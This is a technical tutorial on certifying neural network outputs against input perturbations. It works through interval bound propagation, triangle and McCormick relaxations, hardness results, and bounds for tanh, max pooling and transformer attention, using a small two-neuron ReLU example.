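# Certifying neural network outputs by layer-wise bound propagation and equality relaxation

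## Certifying a network's output when its input can change

Neural network certification, which many papers call verification, means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The property may be that the predicted class stays the same, or that a number the network computes stays below a limit. Such a proof is called a certificate.

Much of the interest in certificates comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change, often too small for a person to notice, that alters the output completely. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, shows a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labels "goldfish" after such a change. Small input changes are also a concern when networks are used as controllers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*,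 worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Simulated flights could not have proved this, because the inputs, such as speeds and courses, vary continuously.

### The network and the perturbation set

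A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector x and computes an affine map, z = Wx + b, where training has fixed the matrix of weights W and the vector of biases b. Each entry of z belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's pre-activation. An activation function σ then acts on each pre-activation separately, and the result, x = σ(z), is the input of the next layer. The last layer usually has no activation function, so a network with two hidden layers computes

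f(x) = W3 σ(W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3.

The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative.

One very small network will serve as the worked example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, and two outputs, s and d:

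- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2

The letter a stands for the activations, to distinguish them from the inputs. For example, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.2, the pre-activations are 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons are on, and the outputs are s = 1 and d = −0.4.

The perturbation set, S, contains all the inputs that a certificate must cover. It usually consists of everything within a distance ε of one given input, and the choice of distance determines its shape. Under the maximum-coordinate distance (ℓ∞), each coordinate may move by up to ε independently, so S is a box. Under the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), the squares of the movements must sum to at most ε², so S is a ball. The ball fits inside the box and is far smaller in many dimensions. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a corner of the box lies 28ε from the centre. A box may also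 have a different width for each coordinate, which is useful when the coordinates measure different things. In the small network, S is the square around (0, 0) with ε = 1.

### Certification as minimisation

All the properties considered here can take one form: some linear function of the outputs must stay positive on the whole of S. Let m be the smallest value of

c·f(x) + c0, over all x in S,

where the vector c and the number c0 encode the property. The property holds exactly when m is above 0.

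A classifier outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The prediction stays the same under every change in S if its score stays above every rival's. So for each rival class, we minimise the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the rival's (c has a 1 in one place and a −1 in another, and c0 is 0). With ten classes there are nine margins to minimise, and all nine minima must be positive. Salman, Yang and colleagues set the problem up this way in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The same setup also covers limits on a single output. For example, to prove that s stays below 2.5 in the small network, we minimise 2.5 − s.

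The formulation also applies to systems that contain a network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the task as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, where F may combine a neural controller with a model of the machine it controls.

A network without activation functions would be easy to certify. A chain of affine maps is itself affine, and we can minimise an affine map over a box by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range lowers the output. This doesn't work with ReLU, because the slope of the output with respect to an input changes whenever a neuron switches on or off.

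We can certify the property without computing m itself. If a method guarantees a number L ≤ m and L is positive, then m is also positive and the property holds everywhere in S. Methods for certification by bounds differ only in how they obtain L and how far it falls below m.

An attack gives an upper bound on m. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in S and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moving back to the nearest point of S whenever a step leaves it. The margin V at the final input cannot be lower than the minimum, so L ≤ m ≤ V. If V is zero or negative, the attack has found a counterexample. A positive V does not prove that m is positive, however long the search took, because the margin may be lower elsewhere in S. In the small network, an attack that reaches the corner (1, 1) finds s = 2, so the margin is 2.5 − s =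 0.5. This is the true minimum, but the attack cannot establish that. Roth similarly objects that testing against particular attacks gives little information about stronger attacks outside the test.

If L is not positive but V is, the property remains undecided. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, therefore returns one of three answers for a property: "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

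### Solving the problem exactly

We can work out the exact answer for the small network in a few lines. Once we fix which neurons are on, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant 0, so the outputs are affine. The two diagonals divide the input square into four triangles, one for each combination of on and off neurons (x1 increases to the right and x2 upwards).

| Neurons on | Triangle | s | d | Range of s | Range of d |
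|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | right | 2·x1 | 2·x2 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| first only | top | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| second only | bottom | x1 − x2 | x2 − x1 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |
| neither | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the rows give the true ranges of [0, 2] for s and [−2, 2] for d. The output s reaches 2 along the entire right-hand edge of the square, while d reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and −2 only at (1, −1).

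The same method works on any ReLU network when S is a box. Each on/off pattern leaves a linear program, which is the problem of minimising a linear function under linear inequalities, and computers solve those quickly. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues had 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex could handle these networks because it split ReLUs into cases only where necessary and could leave many unsplit. Salman and colleagues note that it can still take several hours on a single input of a network of that size.

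Some neurons don't need splitting. Hidden bounds are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's pre-activation that hold for every input in S. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs two cases, as both neurons of the small network do. Good hidden bounds can therefore reduce the number of cases, but Roth points out that computing the exact hidden bounds is as hard as the certification problem itself.

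Almost certainly, no exact method avoids the explosion on every network. Deciding whether S contains an input that violates the property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

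Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange set out to repair in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). As evidence for a yes answer, they use the pattern of which ReLUs are on and off, and check it by solving the corresponding linear program. The original proof relied on the violating input itself, whose coordinates are real numbers, and put no limit on how many digits they might need. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of ReLUs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number is bounded by a constant. Sälzer and Lange also fix the hardness proof, where a component meant to force each input to 0 or 1 had allowed values in between.

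*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives, in passing, a construction that shows why finding a network's exact maximum output can be hard. The construction starts with any graph and gives each node i an input xi in [0, 1]. For each edge between nodes i and j, it adds two neurons, ReLU(xi − xj) and ReLU(xj − xi), whose sum is the absolute difference between xi and xj. The network's output is the total of these differences over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, the output is convex in any one input, so moving that input to at least one of its endpoints, 0 or 1, doesn't lower the output. The maximum therefore occurs at some assignment of zeros and ones. Such an assignment splits the nodes into two groups, and the output counts the edges between them. Maximising the output is therefore the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, even though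 the network has a single hidden layer and no weights except 1 and −1.

Deciding whether a property holds for every allowed input is the complement of deciding whether a violation exists, so it belongs to coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that checking "the output is at most t for all x in S" is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, for any S that contains an open set, however small. This includes boxes and Euclidean balls, so choosing a simpler perturbation set does not remove the difficulty.

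Finding an approximate minimum or maximum is also hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor. They also studied enumerating the affine pieces, the method in the table above. For a network of fixed depth, this takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to the number of inputs. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow any algorithm for logical satisfiability must be, no algorithm can be essentially faster on every network.

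Exact verification can remain hard even when small random noise keeps a network's weights from lining up exactly. In Soltanalian's main theorem, an adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, is added to every weight and bias. No exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The hard networks in the proof have a gap between safe and unsafe that grows with the size of the network, so the noise almost never closes it.

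These results all concern the worst case. They rule out an exact method that is fast on every network, but one could still be fast on many. Soltanalian states explicitly that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard.

### Sound, complete, tight

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Case-by-case solution is both sound and complete, but has the drawback just described. The faster methods keep soundness but give up completeness by using a relaxation, which replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to optimise over. The minimum over the larger set is at most m, so it is a valid L.

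Researchers in the field insist on soundness, and the scoring of their annual verification competition reflects this. In the 2026 edition, which α,β-CROWN won, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, add that the organisers generally do not know the true answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it, because it can do so by supplying an input that anybody can run through the network.

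A bound is tight if it lies close to the true minimum or maximum. How tight it has to be depends on the property being proved. In the small network, the true maximum of s is 2, and the task in the coming sections is to prove that s stays below 2.5. An upper bound of 2.4 would prove this as well as the exact maximum would, but an upper bound of 3 would be too loose, even though it is sound.

When a certificate fails, L was not positive, either because the property is false or because the bound is too loose. With an incomplete method, the failure alone does not show which, so a network without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. The bound can easily be too loose in the small network. Each of a1 and a2 can reach 2, but a1 does so only at the corner (1, 1) and a2 only at (1, −1), where the other neuron's output is 0. A method that bounds the two separately, without tracking their shared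 inputs, has to allow for a total of 4, so it cannot certify the limit on s, even though s always stays at least 0.5 below it.

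## Passing intervals forward from layer to layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that needs the least computation to obtain a guaranteed lower bound L. It computes a range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output. The arithmetic behind IBP is much older than deep learning. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1958 paper on it by Teruo Sunaga. Computer scientists also use this arithmetic to check ordinary numerical programs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) treats it as a case of abstract interpretation, which means running a program on sets of values instead of single values, so that the result contains everything the program could output.

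### The rule for one layer

Suppose that each entry xj of a layer's input lies within a distance rj of a centre μj. The vectors μ and r then describe a box. The layer computes z = Wx + b, and in the sum for neuron i, the term Wij·xj lies within |Wij|·rj of Wij·μj. Adding up the terms gives the interval rule for an affine map:

- new centre: Wμ + b
- new radius: |W|r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W, because uncertainty in an input widens the range of z whether that input's weight is positive or negative. For example, let z = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1, with x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3]. The centre is 3·1 − 2·2 + 1 = 0 and the radius is 3·1 + 2·1 = 5, so z lies in [−5, 5]. It attains these bounds at (0, 3) and (2, 1), and any single affine function on a box likewise attains both of its bounds.

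Subtracting the radius from the centre gives the lower hidden bound l, and adding it gives the upper hidden bound u. Most activation functions, including ReLU, never decrease as z increases, so the activation lies between σ(l) and σ(u). The centre for the next layer is half the sum of these two numbers, and the radius is half their difference. If an activation function decreases somewhere, we instead need its minimum and maximum between l and u.

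The same two steps cover many kinds of layer. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) lists convolutions and average pooling among the affine maps, and max pooling among the non-decreasing functions.

Roth writes the rule without centres. For the lower bound, positive weights multiply the lower ends of the inputs and negative weights multiply the upper ends. Computing both bounds this way takes four matrix products per layer. Using the centre and radius takes two, so the whole calculation requires about as much computation as running the network twice. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds normally, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, and two minutes with a competing method based on a linear relaxation. The running time of IBP grows in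 proportion to the number of layers, while that of back-substitution, which the next sections introduce, grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Why the result is sound

Tang proves soundness by induction over the layers, showing that for every input in S, the network's values at each layer lie inside that layer's box.

At the input, the box is S itself or, if S is a ball, a box that contains it, so the claim holds there. If the vector entering a layer lies in that layer's box, the claim also holds for the next layer. The interval rule gives the minimum and maximum of each pre-activation over the box, so the true pre-activation satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u. Because σ never decreases, σ(l) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(u), and the activations lie in the next box. By induction, the claim holds at every layer through to the output.

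The argument only requires each box to contain the true values, so a box can be larger than necessary. If another sound method gives a narrower range for a neuron, we can use that range instead, and all later bounds remain sound.

### The small network

The hidden layer of the small network has weight matrix rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output layer has the same matrix, since s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2. For input intervals with centre 0 and radius 1, the rule gives the following intervals.

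| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| z1 and z2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| s | 2 | 2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| d | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

With an upper bound of 4 on s, the lower bound on 2.5 − s is L = −1.5, so the proof that s stays below 2.5 fails.

The interval for d, however, is exact. Within the box of activations, d is largest at the corner a1 = 2, a2 = 0, which the input (1, 1) produces. The largest s is at the corner a1 = 2, a2 = 2, which no input produces.

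IBP can still prove the limit on s for a smaller perturbation set. If both inputs range over [−ε, ε], the interval bound on s is 4ε and the true maximum is 2ε. IBP therefore certifies the limit for every ε below 0.625, although the limit holds for every ε below 1.25.

### Where the excess comes from

When S is a box, the intervals for the first hidden layer are exact in any network. The excess begins at the second affine map. Its inputs are neurons that depend on the same network inputs, so they can't vary independently, but their intervals contain no information about this dependence.

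The loss occurs even without ReLU. In the small network, z1 + z2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic adds [−2, 2] to [−2, 2] and gives [−4, 4]. The input x2 cancels in the true sum, but it adds 1 to the interval's radius through z1 and another 1 through z2. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a simpler example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the interval rule gives [−1, 1]. The book calls intervals "non-relational" because they don't represent relations between values.

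We can write down the loss of precision for any two affine maps in a row. Applying W1 and then W2 is the same as applying the single matrix W2W1, so the true radius of the output is |W2W1|r. The interval rule takes absolute values at each step and gives |W2||W1|r. The centres always agree, so the two results differ only in radius. For the small network without ReLU, W2W1 has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), while |W2||W1| has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The true radius of both outputs is therefore 2, and the interval radius is 4. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the same comparison for chains of any length.

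Each entry of W2W1 is a sum over the paths from one input to one output, with one path through each hidden neuron. Each path contributes the product of its two weights. The true radius uses the absolute value of this sum, while the interval radius uses the sum of the contributions' absolute values. The two radii are equal for every box only if no two paths between the same input and output have contributions of opposite sign.

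Networks without negative weights meet this condition, but it is very restrictive for other networks. If no weight is zero, any one hidden neuron determines the sign of every entry in W2W1. Each entry corresponds to one input and one output, and its sign is the product of the signs of the neuron's weights from that input and to that output. If W2W1 is a 10 by 10 matrix, we can choose only 19 of its 100 signs freely.

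The excess can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Suppose we apply the small network's matrix repeatedly, with no activation functions. Two applications double both inputs, so the true radius doubles every two layers, while the interval radius doubles at every layer. After 20 layers, the true radius is 2¹⁰ times the original and the interval radius is 2²⁰ times the original, so the interval is 1,024 times too wide.

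Random weights lead to similar growth. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius, so 1 is exact and values near 0 are very loose. They calculate it from the average radii of networks with independent Gaussian weights, a common way to initialize training. For two affine layers with h hidden neurons between them, the tightness is about 1.25/√h. The path contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows like √h, while the sum of their absolute values grows like h. With 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide.

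Depth multiplies this effect, since the upper limit on tightness contains one such factor for every two layers. For six layers with at least 500 neurons between them, the limit is 0.056³, which is less than 0.0002. Smaller weights don't help, because they shrink the true radius and the interval radius by the same factor. In wide two-layer networks, adding ReLU raises tightness by a factor of only about √2. Mao and colleagues also measured untrained convolutional networks with ReLU and found the same trends: tightness declined polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

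Intervals can become much wider even when a network only reproduces its data. In another of their theorems, the data have many coordinates but lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and the network compresses each point to k numbers and then reconstructs it exactly. For k = 100 and a very large number of coordinates, the output intervals are about 64 times wider than the input intervals. The smallest box that contains the true outputs is about 8 times wider than the input box, so most of the widening comes from working layer by layer.

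ReLU adds a further loss, because the possible activations of a layer usually form a bent shape that doesn't fill its box. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier on the square [−1, 1]². Its true minimum margin is 0.3, so the predicted class never changes. IBP can't prove this because it gives L = −0.6, although the smallest box around the true outputs would have been enough.

### Merging the last layer with the margin

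One part of the excess is easy to remove. It arises from bounding a class margin from below by subtracting the upper bound on the rival's score from the lower bound on the predicted class's score. This subtraction lets the last hidden layer take different values for the two scores.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this by eliding, or merging, the last affine layer. If a is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, the outputs are Wa + b, and the quantity to minimise is

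c·(Wa + b) + c0 = (Wᵀc)·a + c·b + c0.

This is a single affine function of a. We first multiply c by the transpose of W to get Wᵀc, and then apply the interval rule once. For a class margin, Wᵀc is the predicted class's row of W minus the rival's row. Tang puts these differences into the last weight matrix, so every output of the network is a margin.

Whether merging tightens the bound depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose a hidden neuron whose activation has radius r enters the predicted class's score with weight p and the rival's with weight q. If we bound the scores separately, the neuron adds (|p| + |q|)r to the radius of the margin. After merging, it adds |p − q|r. This is smaller when p and q have the same sign. For example, with p = 3 and q = 2, the contribution falls from 5r to r. If the signs are opposite, the contribution stays the same, so merging never makes the bound looser.

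Suppose we want to prove that d stays below s + 1 in the small network, which means that s − d + 1 stays positive. The separate bounds s ≥ 0 and d ≤ 2 give L = −1. Merging turns s − d into 2·a2, which is at least 0, so L = 1. This is the true minimum, and it proves the property. Merging doesn't help with the limit on s. The expression 2.5 − s = 2.5 − a1 − a2 involves only one output, so nothing cancels and L is still −1.5.

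To test how merging affects training, Gowal and colleagues trained networks with and without it on MNIST, with ε = 0.4 and pixel values between 0 and 1. They merged the last layer in both cases when computing the final certificates. For their smallest network, merging during training reduced the median certified error (the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that lack a certificate) from 30.09% to 26.21% with one loss function and from 25.67% to 24.94% with another. For the largest network, it changed the error by at most 0.3 percentage points. These figures measure the effect on training, which may differ from how much merging tightens the bound on a fixed network.

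Merging stops at the last ReLU, since ReLU isn't affine. Roth notes that linear bounds on the activation functions let positive and negative weights cancel in earlier layers too, although these bounds introduce some looseness of their own.

### Looseness in trained networks

Training changes the weights, so the results for random weights may no longer apply. Mao and colleagues therefore also measured the tightness of trained ReLU networks. To avoid computing the true range of the outputs over a whole perturbation set, they considered perturbations around each input that are too small to switch any neuron on or off. The network is affine over these perturbations, so after removing the neurons that are off, we can again compare the absolute value of the product of the weight matrices with the product of their absolute values. In the small network, the tightness is 0.5 wherever both neurons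 are on.

This local measure leaves out the loss at unstable neurons. On a small MNIST network, its average relative error compared with the exact tightness was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and rose to 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

The most direct measurements of looseness without interval training come from Mao and colleagues, who trained a four-layer convolutional network on PGD-attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's tightness was 0.001 when trained with ε = 2/255 and 0.007 with ε = 8/255, so its intervals widen roughly 1,000 and 140 times as fast as the true ranges as the perturbation grows from zero. The same architecture reached 0.803 and 0.977 when trained with interval bounds.

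Training on attacked images, like ordinary training, doesn't use interval bounds. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, it barely changed the tightness of the bounds at any ε, so the bounds are probably about as loose for networks trained in the ordinary way.

Gowal and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this from ordinarily trained MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, the error rate under PGD attacks was 27.72%, so most images might still have been certifiable. But they could not bring the certified error below 100%, even using an exact solver with ten minutes per image and a linear-programming relaxation as a fallback. Intervals alone would probably not have done better, because such a relaxation is at least as tight as intervals when both use the same hidden-layer bounds.

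The weights also determine how loose the more sophisticated methods are. Tang proves results about linear relaxations that take their hidden bounds from intervals, but does not test any networks. One theorem concerns ReLU networks with h neurons in every layer, no biases, and all weights equal to 1/hᵖ for some number p. Each affine map then multiplies the radius of a box by h·h⁻ᵖ = h¹⁻ᵖ. If p is above 1, the error of the relaxation shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper. If p is below 1 and ε is above 1/√h, the average error over random inputs grows without limit.

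Plain intervals are exact in both cases. When no weight is negative, raising an input never lowers an output. The smallest output therefore occurs when every input is at its lower bound, and IBP computes that value. The relaxation does worse because it places a sloping line under each unstable ReLU. For z in [−2, 2] that line is z/2, which allows the activation to be as low as −1, while the interval rule keeps it at 0 or above. If p is below 1, later layers magnify the error.

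Tang also shows that substituting linear bounds all the way back to the input can give a result arbitrarily worse than stopping at a hidden layer's interval bounds. Tang's algorithm, IBP-Lin, always computes interval bounds. Where it also computes linear bounds, it keeps the tighter of the two for each neuron.

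## Replacing each activation function with inequalities

Interval bounds don't record how a neuron's activation depends on its pre-activation. In the small network, z1 lies in [−2, 2] and a1 in [0, 2], so the intervals allow z1 = −2 together with a1 = 2. We can get tighter bounds by keeping both values as variables and limiting which pairs are allowed.

### From an equation to inequalities

We can restate the minimisation of c·f(x) + c0 over S using one variable for each pre-activation and activation. The constraints are z = Wx + b for each affine map and x = σ(z) for each neuron, where x is now the neuron's activation.

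The affine equations are easy to handle, but the equation x = σ(z) is not, because its solutions don't form a convex set. A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The graph of ReLU contains (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 1), because ReLU(0) = 0. When we minimise a linear function over a convex set, every local minimum is a global minimum. On a non-convex set, a solver that improves its solution step by step can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

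Salman and colleagues therefore replace each equation with two inequalities that hold for l ≤ z ≤ u:

lower(z) ≤ x ≤ upper(z)

The lower function is convex and never above σ, and the upper function is concave and never below σ. The points between them form a convex set.

If the hidden bounds l and u are sound, the true activation σ(z) always lies between the two functions, so every run of the network still satisfies all the constraints. The minimum can therefore only stay the same or fall, which makes it a valid L.

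### The triangle relaxation

For an unstable ReLU neuron, the tightest choice of the two functions gives three linear inequalities, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used to speed up an exact search:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities come from ReLU, which is the larger of 0 and z. ReLU is convex, so no convex lower bound can be tighter. The third bounds ReLU from above by the chord, the straight line joining the ends of its graph at (l, 0) and (u, u). Any concave function that stays above ReLU is at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it can't fall below the chord between those points.

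The inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base is |l| and its height is u, so its area is |l|u/2. For l = −2 and u = 2, the area is 2, compared with 8 for the rectangle given by interval bounds.

Stable neurons need no relaxation, because x = z for a neuron that is always on and x = 0 for one that is always off, and both equations are already linear.

The hidden bounds therefore determine how much each neuron adds to the looseness. Widening [−2, 2] to [−4, 4] raises the triangle's area from 2 to 8, while narrowing it to [−0.5, 2] lowers the area to 0.5. If we raise l to 0, the triangle disappears. Loose hidden bounds also make some stable neurons look unstable, and each unnecessary triangle can loosen the bounds in later layers.

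### The linear program for the small network

When S is a box, all the constraints are now linear, so the relaxed problem is a linear program. To find the largest s in the small network, we maximise a1 + a2 subject to:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1 and a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1
- a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Adding the two upper inequalities gives

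a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The program reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1 and both activations may be as high as 1.5. The smallest possible s is 0, so the relaxation gives the range [0, 3]. This is tighter than the interval result of [0, 4] because x2 cancels in z1 + z2, but it still doesn't prove that s stays below 2.5, since the lower bound on 2.5 − s rises only from −1.5 to −0.5.

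If both inputs range over [−ε, ε] instead, the upper bound is 3ε. The linear program then certifies the limit for every ε below about 0.83. Interval bounds certify it only for ε below 0.625, while the limit actually holds for ε up to 1.25.

The excess comes from the triangles. Tighter hidden bounds over S would not reduce it, since [−2, 2] is the exact range of z1 and z2. At the input (1, 0) both true activations are 1, but the program may place both neurons on the upper edges of their triangles. Although each triangle is the smallest convex region for its own neuron, the two together need not be the smallest convex region for the pair.

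### Hidden bounds from linear programs

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the pre-activations after the first layer. We can get tighter bounds from the relaxation by minimising and maximising each pre-activation subject to the constraints of the layers before it. These bounds are still not exact, because the triangle relaxations in earlier layers are loose.

This takes two linear programs per neuron, so a network with 10,000 hidden neurons may need 20,000 programs for every input we want to certify. We can skip a neuron if bounds that are faster to compute already prove it stable. The programs for one layer can run in parallel, but they need the bounds from the previous layer, and they grow with depth. Salman and colleagues needed a cluster with 1,000 CPU nodes to solve them exactly in a large experiment. Most practical methods instead solve the relaxed problem approximately by substitution.

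Ehlers starts with interval bounds and then tightens the bounds on every neuron with linear programs, in several rounds if necessary. He also adds a constraint that the property is violated. The bounds then only have to hold for inputs that violate the property, so they can be narrower than bounds for all of S.

In the small network, this is enough to prove the limit on s. Suppose that some input gives a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. We know that a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5. Since x2 lies in [−1, 1], both z1 and z2 are then at least −0.5, instead of −2. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper inequality becomes a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4 for each neuron, and adding the two gives

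a1 + a2 ≤ 0.8(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This contradicts a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5, so no input violates the limit. The drawback is that the bounds depend on the property, so for a classifier we would have to recompute them for each rival class.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh rises from −1 to 1 in the same way. Both are convex for negative z and concave for positive z. We can bound them with chords and tangents. Li and colleagues explain how to choose these lines for the sine function, which curves in the same way between −π and π.

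| Range of z | Shape of the curve | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | convex | tangent | chord |
| l ≥ 0 | concave | chord | tangent |
| l < 0 < u | convex, then concave | tangent | tangent |

For x = tanh(z) on [0, 2], the chord gives x ≥ 0.48z, and the tangent at z = 1 gives x ≤ 0.42z + 0.342. The tangent at any other point in the range is also a valid upper bound, so we can choose the point to suit the property.

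When the range contains 0, some tangents cross the curve. The upper line that is tightest at the left end meets the curve there and touches it again further right. On [−2, 2], it touches tanh at about z = 0.77. If the touching point would lie beyond u, the chord is the upper line instead. The lower line follows the same rule from the right end.

The tightest convex region for tanh on a range like [−2, 2] has two straight edges and two curved ones that follow tanh. Using only straight lines makes the region somewhat larger but keeps the problem a linear program. Unlike a stable ReLU neuron, a tanh neuron needs a relaxation unless its range is a single point, because the curve has no straight part.

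### Max pooling and products

A max-pooling neuron returns the largest of its inputs p1, …, pk. If li is the lower bound on pi, Ehlers bounds the output y by

- y ≥ pi for every i
- y ≤ (the largest li) + (p1 − l1) + … + (pk − lk)

To prove the upper inequality, suppose pj is the largest input. Then y = pj = lj + (pj − lj). The first term is at most the largest lower bound. The second is at most the sum, because it is one of the sum's terms and none of them is negative.

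Ehlers calls these inequalities the tightest possible linear constraints, but Salman and colleagues point out that they are not optimal. They are the tightest if only lower bounds on the inputs are known, but upper bounds can improve them. For example, with two inputs in [0, 1], they allow y = 2 when both inputs are 1. The maximum can never exceed 1, so adding y ≤ 1 tightens the relaxation.

Some networks also multiply two variables, p and q. If p lies in [lp, up] and q in [lq, uq], then (p − lp)(q − lq) cannot be negative. Expanding this product gives a linear lower bound on pq, and the other combinations of bounds give the remaining three of the McCormick inequalities:

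- pq ≥ lq·p + lp·q − lp·lq
- pq ≥ uq·p + up·q − up·uq
- pq ≤ lq·p + up·q − up·lq
- pq ≤ uq·p + lp·q − lp·uq

These are the tightest linear bounds for a single product, but they can still be loose. If p and q both lie in [−1, 1], the inequalities allow any value from −1 to 1 at p = q = 0, where the true product is 0. At the centre of the box, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is half the product of the two interval widths, so halving both widths reduces the gap to a quarter.

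### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, need these product bounds in every attention layer. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image, each represented by a vector. An attention head applies affine maps to each token to compute three further vectors, called its query, key and value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token j and divides by a constant, which gives a score sj. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

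wj = eˢʲ / (eˢ¹ + … + eˢᴷ),

where K is the number of tokens. The head's output is the average of the values with these weights.

If the input can change, the queries and keys may both vary, so each attention score is a sum of products of variables. The weighted average also multiplies variables. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) bounds both steps with linear inequalities for products. For the softmax, it bounds each exponential separately and adds the results to bound the denominator. The exponential function is convex, so a chord bounds it from above and a tangent from below.

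A linear program can include all four McCormick inequalities, but substitution uses only one lower and one upper bound for each product. The 2020 method always picks the same pair. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead combine both upper bounds, U1 and U2. The smaller of the two equals U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2). For any α between 0 and 1, the line αz never lies above ReLU(z), so replacing the ReLU with this line gives a valid linear bound:

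(1 − α)U1 + αU2

They combine the lower bounds in the same way and then search for values of α that make the certificate succeed.

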